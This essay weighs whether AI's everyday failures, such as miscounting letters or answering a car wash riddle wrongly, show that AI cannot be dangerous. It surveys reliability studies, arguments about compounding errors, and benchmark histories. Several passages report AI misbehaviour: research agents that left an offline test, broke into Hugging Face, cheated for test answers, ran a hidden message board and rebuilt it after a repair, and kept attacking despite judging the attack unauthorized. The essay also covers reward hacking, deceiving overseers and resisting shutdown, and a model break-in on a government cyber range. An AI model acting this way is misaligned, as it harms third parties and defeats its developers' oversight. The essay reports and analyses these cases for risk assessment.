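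Test conditions made an even bigger difference. Chorrocks found that every GPT model failed with the "thinking" setting off, and that all except GPT-5.4 passed with it on. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 20 trials, and then in 100 more, when given only short instructions for reasoning in steps. When the same instructions were part of longer prompts from a working product, the success rate fell to 30% with one prompt and 0% with another. An honest experiment could therefore support either the claim that Claude could solve the riddle or the claim that it couldn't.

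More thinking time does not always help. One model that Larni and colleagues tested recognised palindromes 95% of the time without thinking and 89% with it.

The riddle also exposed a real weakness, one more interesting than miscounting letters. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven downloadable models, and six favoured walking. When the researchers hid or contradicted the distance, every model shifted towards driving, but changing the goal had smaller, inconsistent effects. The models were apparently applying a rule of thumb that people walk short distances, and the purpose of the trip had too little influence to override it.

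Repeated trials show that a single answer is weak evidence of what a model knows. In Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 11 models correctly chose driving when asked once, but only five did so in all ten later trials. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the first attempt for a ridiculous reason, that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution, and was then wrong in all ten repeats. This undermines the other half of Gwern's rule, because one correct answer doesn't prove the presence of knowledge either.

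Wunderlich's company sells a service that supplies models with extra context, so it has some interest in failures that context can fix. But unlike most people who post failures, it also put the question to 10,000 people, and only 71.5% of them answered "drive". Firestone warns against comparing machines in bad conditions with humans at their best, and this result is a good reason to heed that warning.

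If a chatbot answers a question correctly 99.9% of the time and a million people ask it, about a thousand of them will get a wrong answer. One screenshot is enough for a viral post, so such a post is very weak evidence about the error rate. Ten failures out of ten are much better evidence. A model that was right half the time would fail ten times in a row by chance only about once in a thousand sets of ten, and 33 of Wunderlich's 53 models failed every time.

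The best support for premise 1 comes from failures that persist under decent conditions. One of Larni and colleagues' tasks was to copy out the characters between two numbered positions in a long text. Even with four worked examples in the prompt, the best result was below 7%. This is much stronger evidence than a screenshot. But the models were fairly small and had no tools, and a simple program does the task perfectly, so the result does not extend to an agent that can write one.

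### Karpathy's two explanations

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, argued that people disagree about AI partly because they have used different products. He said many had tried the free version of ChatGPT in 2025, laughed at its mistakes and based their opinion of AI on them. His main example was ChatGPT's voice mode, which was then getting the car wash question wrong in popular videos. Commenting on Karpathy's post, the programmer Willison (2026) noted that people naturally expect an AI they can speak with to be the smartest one, but that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. When asked, it gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff.

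According to Thurrott (2026), OpenAI replaced that model in July with GPT-Live-1 for paying customers and a smaller "mini" version for everyone else. The "seventeen" video came two months later, so the upgrade did not solve the problem. Husk asked why a user's repeated objections had not made the voice mode consult a stronger model, and Landymore reported that the OpenAI employee conceded this was a good point.

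Karpathy is right about voice mode, but only some of the failures come from old models. TechRadar's reporter was using GPT-5.5, then the latest model in ChatGPT, and it still recommended walking to the car wash.

Axios' *The three realities of AI* built on Karpathy's post and divided the public into three camps. Doubters think of AI as glitchy chatbots and viral failures and do not use its full capabilities. Power users run agents around the clock. Resisters understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it. The third camp shows that a person can reject AI without underestimating it. The scheme has no obvious place for someone who uses the best models every day and remains unimpressed. Axios also cites an Anthropic report which found that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often, but some of that difference may exist because people who get little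 out of AI stop using it.

Karpathy's other explanation, which applies even to people with the newest models, is that recent progress has been fastest in technical fields such as programming and mathematics. Someone who uses AI for advice or everyday writing will therefore have seen much less of it.

The training method is one reason a model can be better at some tasks than others. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, rewards a model's attempts at a task according to a score. For a programming task, another program can produce the score by running the code against a set of tests. This is quick and objective, and developers can repeat it an enormous number of times. No such test can show whether a wedding speech is moving, so developers rely on human judges or other models, whose scores are slower to collect or easier to get wrong.

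The other reason is money. Businesses pay well for AI that can program, so the companies assign most of their effort to it.

Together these explain much of AI's uneven ability. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. A computer can check the results on both tests.

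The first reason does not explain failures at letter counting well, because the number of r's in a word is easy to check automatically, so reinforcement learning ought to work very well on it. The commercial reason fits better, since few businesses would pay for a model that is excellent at counting letters. If that is right, some visible failures persist because companies have had little reason to fix them, and these failures are a poor guide to what is difficult for AI.

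### What the sceptic can fairly reply

When a product makes a silly mistake, it can sound like an excuse to say that the customer should have used a different model with a different setting. The analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison quoted in February 2026, made roughly this complaint. OpenAI had described a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them, and Evans thought this was a way to avoid admitting that most people had not found much use for the product. He also said that at least 90% of users do not pay. Most people therefore know AI through the free product, and it is fair to judge that product's reliability.

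Some AI products reach people who never chose to use them, such as the AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, that Google places in its search results. *Google's AI may be smart enough to write code, but spelling?* (Divya, 2026) reported that in May 2026 these summaries were confidently miscounting the letters in "Google" and "Gmail". Google replied that counting within words was a known challenge for language models. When a PC Gamer reporter asked how many r's are in "enigmatic", the summary answered one, then spelled the word correctly, with no r (*'There are two 'P's in the word Google'*). Even if some other model would have done better, that does not excuse the search engine's errors.

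The criticism is even fairer given what the companies claim about their systems. Minimaxir accepted that "blueberry" was a trick question but thought it silly to claim that GPT-5 works at the level of a PhD when it can't count the letters in a word. Reliability also matters more than peak ability for many purposes, because if an assistant handles a request correctly only eight times out of ten, someone has to check all ten results.

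Sceptics can reply that people also select impressive demonstrations, much as they select embarrassing failures. Gwern's page of GPT-3 poems and parodies was very persuasive in 2020, though Gwern openly said that it took about three to five attempts to get one worth showing. A system that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, and an audience that sees only the success cannot tell it from a reliable system. In *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion of how to test the model properly, one participant complained that people like to share good samples but critics like to share bad ones even more.

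Selection affects some demonstrations more than others. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is valid however many failed attempts came before it, and nobody writes a valid one by luck. It shows that AI can do such a thing, but not how often. Working that out would require knowing how many problems the same systems tried and failed to solve, which announcements of success seldom include.

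## Whether a flawed system can be dangerous

Premise 2 holds that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe without the missing ability. The grass column assumes this, as do most of the jokes, and so treats a machine that is very bad at football pitches as no threat to civilisation. The same kind of mistake makes other people more worried, because someone may soon install the machine in a hospital.

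*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article for The Atlantic (Wong, 2025), reports the view of Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and fellow at Mozilla, that a model at work in a hospital, a school or a federal agency is more dangerous because of its shortcomings. Raji does not expect superintelligence, and told Wong that the idea of self-improving models that become conscious is "not congruent with the reality of how these systems operate". Raji therefore shares the capability sceptic's doubt but rejects premise 2. Wong mentions a case that Reuters investigated, in which one of Meta's AI characters flirted with an elderly man and persuaded him to visit "her" in New York. He fell on the way and died three days later. The program persuaded him easily, but it was flawed because it presented itself as a real woman he could visit.

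Marcus makes a military version of the argument in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had resisted government use of the company's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in the loop, and Marcus writes that AI is still not reliable enough for such work. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, then got a more accommodating contract from OpenAI. Marcus suspects that talk of world-changing AI made Hegseth more aggressive, in which case the danger came from officials overestimating the technology.

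Most harms of this kind fall on one person or one institution at a time. For a catastrophe to happen, a faulty system would have to control something very large, or the same fault would have to strike in many places at once. The second is plausible because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a small number of models underpin AI products in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a single flaw can spread through all of them. Still, there is much less evidence for a catastrophe of this kind than for individual harms.

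Some people who expect superintelligence also cite today's failures, but as evidence about the developers rather than as reassurance. Nate Soares told Wong that the flaws look small and correctable while AI is "young and dumb", but that a mistake with far more powerful models would mean extinction. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued similarly that companies unable to prove fairly weak systems safe have no reason to expect stronger ones to be safe.

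### The charge of contradiction

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is associated with the charge that people who worry about AI contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI able enough to destroy the world yet too limited to avoid an idiotic blunder. The usual target is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which someone tells a superhuman AI to make as many paperclips as possible and it turns everything, including people, into paperclips. As Singal notes, worriers often cite it to show that a machine could kill everyone without malice. Critics find the scenario absurd, arguing that an AI clever enough to conquer the planet would surely notice that nobody wanted that many paperclips.

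Andreessen does not doubt that AI is capable. In 2026 he called the latest models "as smart as a person", according to TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months ago*. His confidence seems to rest on people being in charge. His 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* describes AI as owned and controlled by people, "like any other technology".

The charge conflates skill at reaching a goal with having the right goal. The paperclip machine pursues its goal without error, but people gave it the wrong goal, and getting better at making paperclips doesn't correct their mistake. In a small real example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race, because the targets earned points. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human graders that the answers were correct,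 without making the answers any more correct.

A better version of the charge is that a superhuman AI would understand what people had meant. It probably would, but training also has to make the system act on that understanding, which is a separate problem. A con artist, for example, usually understands very well what the victim wants but uses that knowledge to cheat them.

The charge does succeed against some stories. If a takeover requires a hundred delicate steps without an error, a machine that often makes errors will probably fail, whatever its goal. Pinker argued more broadly, in his exchange with Alexander, that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that some later model will be more intelligent than people. Pinker's point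 is a fair objection to the idea of an all-powerful machine, but it also weakens premise 2, because if abilities are that separate, failure at one is a poor guide to whether a system has a dangerous amount of another.

### A hardened network

A recent test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, challenges premise 2. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed,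 while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

The voice mode in the "seventeen" video was running on a different model, so the video and the break-ins don't show that the same AI can break into a company but not count to four. The connection is looser, in that the ordinary errors and the break-ins came from one company's products in one autumn. But the test didn't require the models to count letters, so even a model that failed at that could have passed.

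Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats to the result. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was responding to the attack. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and a setup error let the models skip steps they should have needed to reach internal systems. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on such threats, warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. These caveats matter a great deal for estimating the danger to a real company, but much less for premise 2, because none of them concerns the models' mistakes elsewhere.

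Reliability also matters less to an attacker than to a surgeon. Suppose a model got into a network only once in ten attempts. In 20 independent attempts, it would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, and at $168 an attempt, the total cost would be less than $3,400. An attacker might therefore find a use for a system that fails too often for a hospital. This assumes that failed attempts go unnoticed. If defenders are watching, each failure gives them a chance to respond, so the model's unreliability does help protect them.

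### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better test of premise 2, because the same agents showed both the skill and the blunders. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It was measuring how well several models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to be offline, but they reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face and obtained a limited amount of private data there. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

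The agents were looking for help with the test, and their weakness at it helped cause the harm. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

A simple mistake then prolonged the attack. Most of the agents had already obtained the test's answer by cheating, but they had read a paper about the test and reasoned that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. In many cases agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the answer, with no gain in score. This is very close to the combination that seems contradictory in the paperclip story, since the agents were skilled enough to break into another company but not to discover that continuing was pointless.

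One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, but it then turned back to the goal and the attack continued. Written reasoning is an incomplete record of why a model acts as it does, but here it included the relevant objection, so the agents did not simply lack the information that the break-in was wrong.

People who see the incident as an early case of lost control can cite Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated it. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes Cotra as saying it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra fears that later groups of agents will cover their tracks better, so no clearer warning will come. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot". Cotra's figure is an impression, though, and the rest of the way may well be harder. The agents left tens of thousands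 of messages describing what they had done, and they sometimes got in each other's way.

The July incident was not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because their definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses a finer scale, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control, based on how severe and lasting the effects are. The incident was well short of strict loss of control.

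OpenAI was also slow to notice the intrusion. According to OpenAI's timeline, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators made the connection to Hugging Face the next day and then notified the company. This contradicts the usual account, which Singal gave, that OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face told it, but it is only slightly better. Agents had been running commands on Hugging Face's servers since 11 July, Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July, and one OpenAI team had seen signs of the agents' messages in late May.

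Other commentators point to poor engineering. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted by the Los Angeles Times columnist, blames "the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". Breakthrough Journal argues that undetected cheating in training earned rewards, which taught the models to cheat more, and that OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a badly secured environment. OpenAI's investigation largely supports this account. It found that attempts to probe hidden files and system settings became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had reinforced them.

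The Breakthrough Journal article also calls the idea of misalignment incoherent, because people apply the word both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions. People who use the word do need to say whom the model is misaligned with. But in this case OpenAI wanted the agents to stay offline and they did not, so they departed from OpenAI's intentions.

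A harsher judgement is that people at OpenAI were negligent. Newport compares the experiment to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* goes further and argues that talk of rogue AI is convenient for the companies that make AI, because it shifts discussion from what they are choosing to what the technology might decide.

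These accounts are mostly compatible. The car in Kaplan's comparison is out of control, and the person who cut its brake line is to blame. But the accounts differ on what would prevent a repeat. If carelessness was the whole cause, ordinary care should be enough. OpenAI had closed one route and rebuilt the affected system in early July, and the agents had a message board running again by 8 July. However, the staff in charge of that repair had not realized there was a message board, so the repair was hardly a fair test of careful engineering. The Nation also reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own agents, at four companies for Anthropic and one for Meta. Perhaps all three developers were careless, but that would also be a reason for concern.

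### What a catastrophe would require

A catastrophe would take far more than a break-in, so premise 2 may still hold for some better choice of X. Whether it does depends on the scenario. When people use AI as a weapon, they supply the goal, the patience and much of the planning, so the AI has to supply only the expertise they lack. A model that loses track of a long project could still be dangerous when used this way.

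Whether a flawed system can be dangerous also depends on how bad the outcome has to be. According to the Breakthrough Journal article, the RAND study of extinction did not count nuclear war as an extinction threat because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though hundreds of millions or even billions might die. The study did find extinction plausible through the secret mass production of very potent greenhouse gases. The article raises the reasonable question of why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry could not also make more warheads.

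Loss of control requires more of the AI itself than the other scenarios do. Bengio and colleagues say it would require sufficient abilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a setting that gives the AI the opportunity. The table compares their findings on these abilities with the two cases above.

| Ability | Finding of Bengio and colleagues | Later evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
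| Working alone for long periods | Agents fail at longer tasks, lose track of progress and often cannot adapt to obstacles | GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked for 15 hours to break into Zero Energy |
| Deceiving and evading overseers | Simple examples in laboratories, usually with basic failures or detection | OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for two months before the company understood, but left a detailed record |
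| Recognising a test | Leading models are starting to do this reliably | OpenAI's agents reasoned at length about the grader, and got it wrong |
| Surviving attempts at shutdown | One model copied what it took to be its own weights in a laboratory, but models fail at key steps such as identity checks | OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board after a repair, but OpenAI could still end the test runs |
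| Combining these abilities in the real world | Beyond current systems | OpenAI's agents combined some of them for less than two weeks |

Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Their list of those abilities does not include counting letters or getting every fact right. Their finding about long tasks is now the most out of date. Their finding about surviving shutdown remains more accurate, and it is the strongest support for premise 2, because an AI that people can reliably switch off is unlikely to take permanent control from them.

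Loss of control may not require everything on this list. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish the active scenarios in the table from passive ones, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. This could happen without a system deceiving anyone or resisting shutdown, and the unreliable models Raji describes could cause it if enough institutions depended on them.

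## Claims that a limit will last

A temporary limit is a failure that later systems of the same kind overcome, while a lasting limit persists however much developers improve those systems. The strongest reading of premise 3 is that AI lacks some ability because of a lasting limit. People made such claims before AI research began. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replied to objections he called "arguments from various disabilities". In each, the objector grants that machines can do many things but insists that nobody will ever make one do X. His examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new.

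Turing noticed that people usually gave no support for these claims, and suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and useless for anything but one narrow purpose each. He thought many of the limits of 1950 machines came from having very little memory, which need not be true of later machines. He did not think every X was worth pursuing, and said trying to build a machine that enjoyed strawberries and cream would be idiotic.

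The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had better reasons for doubt. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for RAND, he argued that good chess players see which part of the board matters and calculate only there, instead of working through thousands of possible moves. Chess programs could not do this, and a ten-year-old had beaten one of them. Two years later Dreyfus lost a game to Mac Hack, a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining some 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of 1965, which is fair. He may also have been right about how people play, but machines could win without playing the same way.

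Few people concluded from Deep Blue's victory that IBM had built a thinking machine. The complaint that tasks stop counting as intelligence once machines can do them is often called the "AI effect". The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. If people use the word that way, "AI will never be intelligent" is true but doesn't predict what machines will be able to do.

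Moving the standard can be honest, though. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. After seeing Deep Blue play in 1996, he said he had learned that chess does not require thought. A commenter on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, an online post about an OpenAI model, defends the practice more generally, arguing that because nobody has an exact account of human flexibility, the only way to test a machine for it is to keep looking for important things the machine can't do. That is reasonable when the question is whether to call a system intelligent. But Premise 3 needs an ability that someone names in advance, because a system's power to cause a catastrophe does not depend on what people call it.

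### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a mathematical reason to expect a lasting limit. A language model is "autoregressive", which means that it writes one token at a time and bases each on the ones before it. In slides from September 2025, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun supposed that each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

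P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

If each token has an independent 1% chance of error, a 500-token answer has about a 0.7% chance of containing no errors. LeCun added on his slide that the problem cannot be fixed without a major redesign.

The formula is very sensitive to the error rate. If the rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the probability of getting all 500 tokens right rises to 61%. So even on LeCun's assumptions, models could handle increasingly long tasks as long as developers kept reducing the error rate.

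The assumptions are also doubtful. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that it requires the same error rate at every position, independent errors, and no recovery from any of them. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the first assumption, arguing that only about 5% to 10% of tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, depend heavily on distant parts of the text, and that the rest are easy. If 45 of the 500 tokens carried a 1% risk of error and the others almost none, the answer would be correct 64% of the time. However, Arbuzov and colleagues based this account on other people's studies, and nobody had measured all its parts together on one test.

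Recovery makes an even bigger difference. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step but, once off course, has a 10% chance at each step of noticing and getting back. In the long run it will be on course about 91% of the time, whether the task has 500 steps or 50,000. Miranda proposes testing whether real systems that work with an automatic checker behave more like this or more like LeCun's formula. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) develops a more rigorous version of the pessimistic case, but it too assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

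*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical demonstration using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. The system gave each move to a separate call of a fairly small model. It repeated the call until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of any other, and threw out replies with signs of trouble, such as a garbled format.

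If the model picks the right move with probability p, and the wrong votes all go to a single alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p at 99% and a required lead of four votes, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million moves. The chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error is then about 99%, compared with practically zero without voting. The system did complete all the moves without an error.

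The task was unusually convenient because the researchers had defined the steps in advance. Voting also helps only if the model makes different mistakes on different attempts. Arbuzov and colleagues note that it works for slips in reasoning but not for a fact the model never learned, because every attempt then tends to fail in the same way. LeCun did identify a real weakness. *LEAD* (2026) reports that larger models make fewer mistakes per step but that size alone does not stop the mistakes from compounding, so somebody still has to break long tasks into parts.

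By late 2026, though, AI systems were routinely doing things that the formula seems to rule out. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical break-in took 15 hours, and the Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines. LeCun could reply that a computer checked every step of the proof, and that adding a checker is the kind of redesign he had in mind. But then his argument is only about language models working alone, and it does not show that AI companies will fail to build systems that complete long tasks, as premise 3 requires.

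### Puzzles that defeated the models

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which many people took as proof that reasoning models do not really reason. The paper compared models that write out their reasoning with similar models that do not, on puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. The models without written reasoning did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on hard ones. Apple's summary, *Illusion of Thinking* (2025), adds that reasoning models failed to use explicit algorithms and reasoned inconsistently from one puzzle to another.

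A reply appeared within the month. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others needed answers longer than the models could write. It also argued that the length of a solution is a poor measure of its difficulty. The first objection is decisive for the puzzles it applies to, because a model should not be marked down for failing to solve a puzzle that has no solution. The objection about answer length explains less, because Meyerson and colleagues report that success at the Towers of Hanoi collapsed after five or six disks, and seven disks need only 127 moves.

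LeCun's formula fits this collapse fairly well. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that made a mistake on 1% of moves would solve the puzzle about 53% of the time with six disks, 8% with eight and 0.003% with ten. On a graph, the model would seem to suddenly lose the ability to think, although its error rate per move had not changed. Apple's result therefore probably reflects compounding errors more than a separate limit, and Meyerson and colleagues overcame the problem at 20 disks five months later.

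The other famous set of puzzles is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy. Chollet reasoned that language models mostly reuse patterns from their training, while intelligence is the ability to learn new skills from little experience, so he made every puzzle new and kept some secret.

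For years the results supported Chollet. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved only about 5% in 2024, though models had grown enormously. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing time. Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough. He had been right that larger models with more training text would not be enough, but what else was needed became available within months.

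Chollet and colleagues then released a harder set, on which o3 scored about 3%, and later the interactive ARC-AGI-3, which GPT-6 Astra has nearly solved. Chollet proposed that general intelligence will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. By that standard, the repeated search for new tasks is itself the test, and it can end. This was his answer to the possible objection that the new sets are an example of the AI effect, in which people set a new test whenever a machine passes the old one.

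### Proofs that models must make mistakes

Some researchers have tried to prove that language models will always "hallucinate", meaning that they will present false statements as facts. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a method that goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Georg Cantor. The proof starts with a list of questions and any list of models that a computer could generate. It then defines the correct answers so that the answer to the first question differs from the first model's reply, the answer to the second question differs from the second model's reply, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question, and a slightly longer version of the proof makes each of them wrong about infinitely many.

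The proof is valid, but its conclusion is modest. It applies to every computer program and, if the brain is a kind of computer, also to people. It doesn't establish how often the errors occur, and they could all be on questions that nobody will ask. It also doesn't support premise 2, since people who make mistakes have caused many catastrophes.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) gives a more practical account. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't read them can only guess. The paper shows that, after pre-training, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share that appeared exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

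Post-training could fix this by teaching the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. The paper argues that hallucination need not be permanent, although people often cite it as proof that it is. A model can always decline to answer, and the paper recommends tests that penalise confident errors. But a model that declined whenever it had any doubt would not be much use. In 2026 Live Science still listed factual consistency among the failures of frontier models, so this limit has lasted in practice, although no theorem shows that it must last in its present form.

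### Marcus's questions and a bet about pictures

In January 2020 Gary Marcus published sentences that GPT-2 had completed absurdly, and concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. In 2022 Scott Alexander tried nine of these failures on a newer version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers are marked, according to *My Bet* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He also tried six questions that the original GPT-3 had got wrong. In one, a thirsty person with a cold drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and the original model had continued, "You are now dead." The newer version scored four and a half out of six. In 2023 GPT-4 answered all 15 correctly, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*.

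Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, replied to Alexander that developers had remedied some examples without solving any of the general problems, such as physical and social reasoning. His collaborator Ernest Davis objected that Alexander had retested only the questions the old model got wrong. If a model answers at random and is right half the time, half of its failures will seem fixed when they are retested, even though nothing has improved. When Davis went through the full set of questions, he found a much smaller improvement and some backsliding. His objection weakens the GPT-3 result considerably, but it can hardly explain GPT-4's score, because a model that was right half the time would get 15 out of 15 about once in 33,000 attempts.

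GPT-4's training text might also have included the answers, since Marcus's questions were famous by then. A commenter on the post reported that GPT-4 did just as well after they changed a couple of the questions, which is reassuring, though the sample is very small.

Marcus also offered to bet that he and Davis, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. He would very probably have won, but almost any system would show some failures, and many people would fail such a test too. So although Marcus did badly on the particular questions, his general forecast held up, but it supports a much weaker conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* sensibly concludes that the early GPT models had not settled whether this kind of AI could do everything a brain does. A commenter on the GPT-4 post suggested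 a better test. If some class of problems will stay hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark that they keep failing.

Alexander's bet on image models came closer to that, because both sides agreed on the terms beforehand. In June 2022 the commenter Vitor argued that the image generator DALL-E 2 confused the parts of a scene because it had no internal model of the world, and that solving this would be about as hard as solving AI itself. Alexander bet Vitor $100 that an image model would solve the problem by June 2025. The test had five prompts, including a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut and a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if a model got every detail right in at least one of ten attempts on three of the five prompts. The scores below come from Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

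| Date | Model | Prompts correct | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 of 5 | Edwin Chen's data-labelling team, after Alexander had claimed 3 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Chen |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern as judge agreeing |

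Alexander won, and the last model succeeded on its first attempt at each prompt. He had originally expected "a few months" of research to fix such problems, but it took three years. Vitor conceded but complained, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* acknowledges, that Alexander had shifted the terms slightly and claimed victory too early. The same post reports that Marcus called the bet a straw man and suggested that the prompts had contaminated the training data. Alexander answered that the model did equally well on new prompts of similar difficulty.

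A separate set of tests supports the general trend. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) found that ChatGPT-4o did much better in July 2025 than in November 2024, when ChatGPT had failed on 11 of the requests even after three attempts, though it still made mistakes. Alexander also found a prompt that the winning model failed on, involving a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. He suspected that the model was losing track of the details, as a person might after hearing the request once, but admitted that he couldn't prove it.

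### Pinker's forecasts

Steven Pinker's predictions are unusually easy to check, because he has made them in public for years and Alexander has kept a record of them. In Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (June 2022), Pinker asked whether each larger GPT would avoid the blunders that Marcus and Davis had found in the one before, and answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He thought that huge amounts of training text could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world.

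Pinker's deeper objection was to the idea of general intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. On this view, people will build "better and better gadgets" but never a superintelligence. Aaronson replied with the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Most people would call that superintelligent, even if they couldn't define the word.

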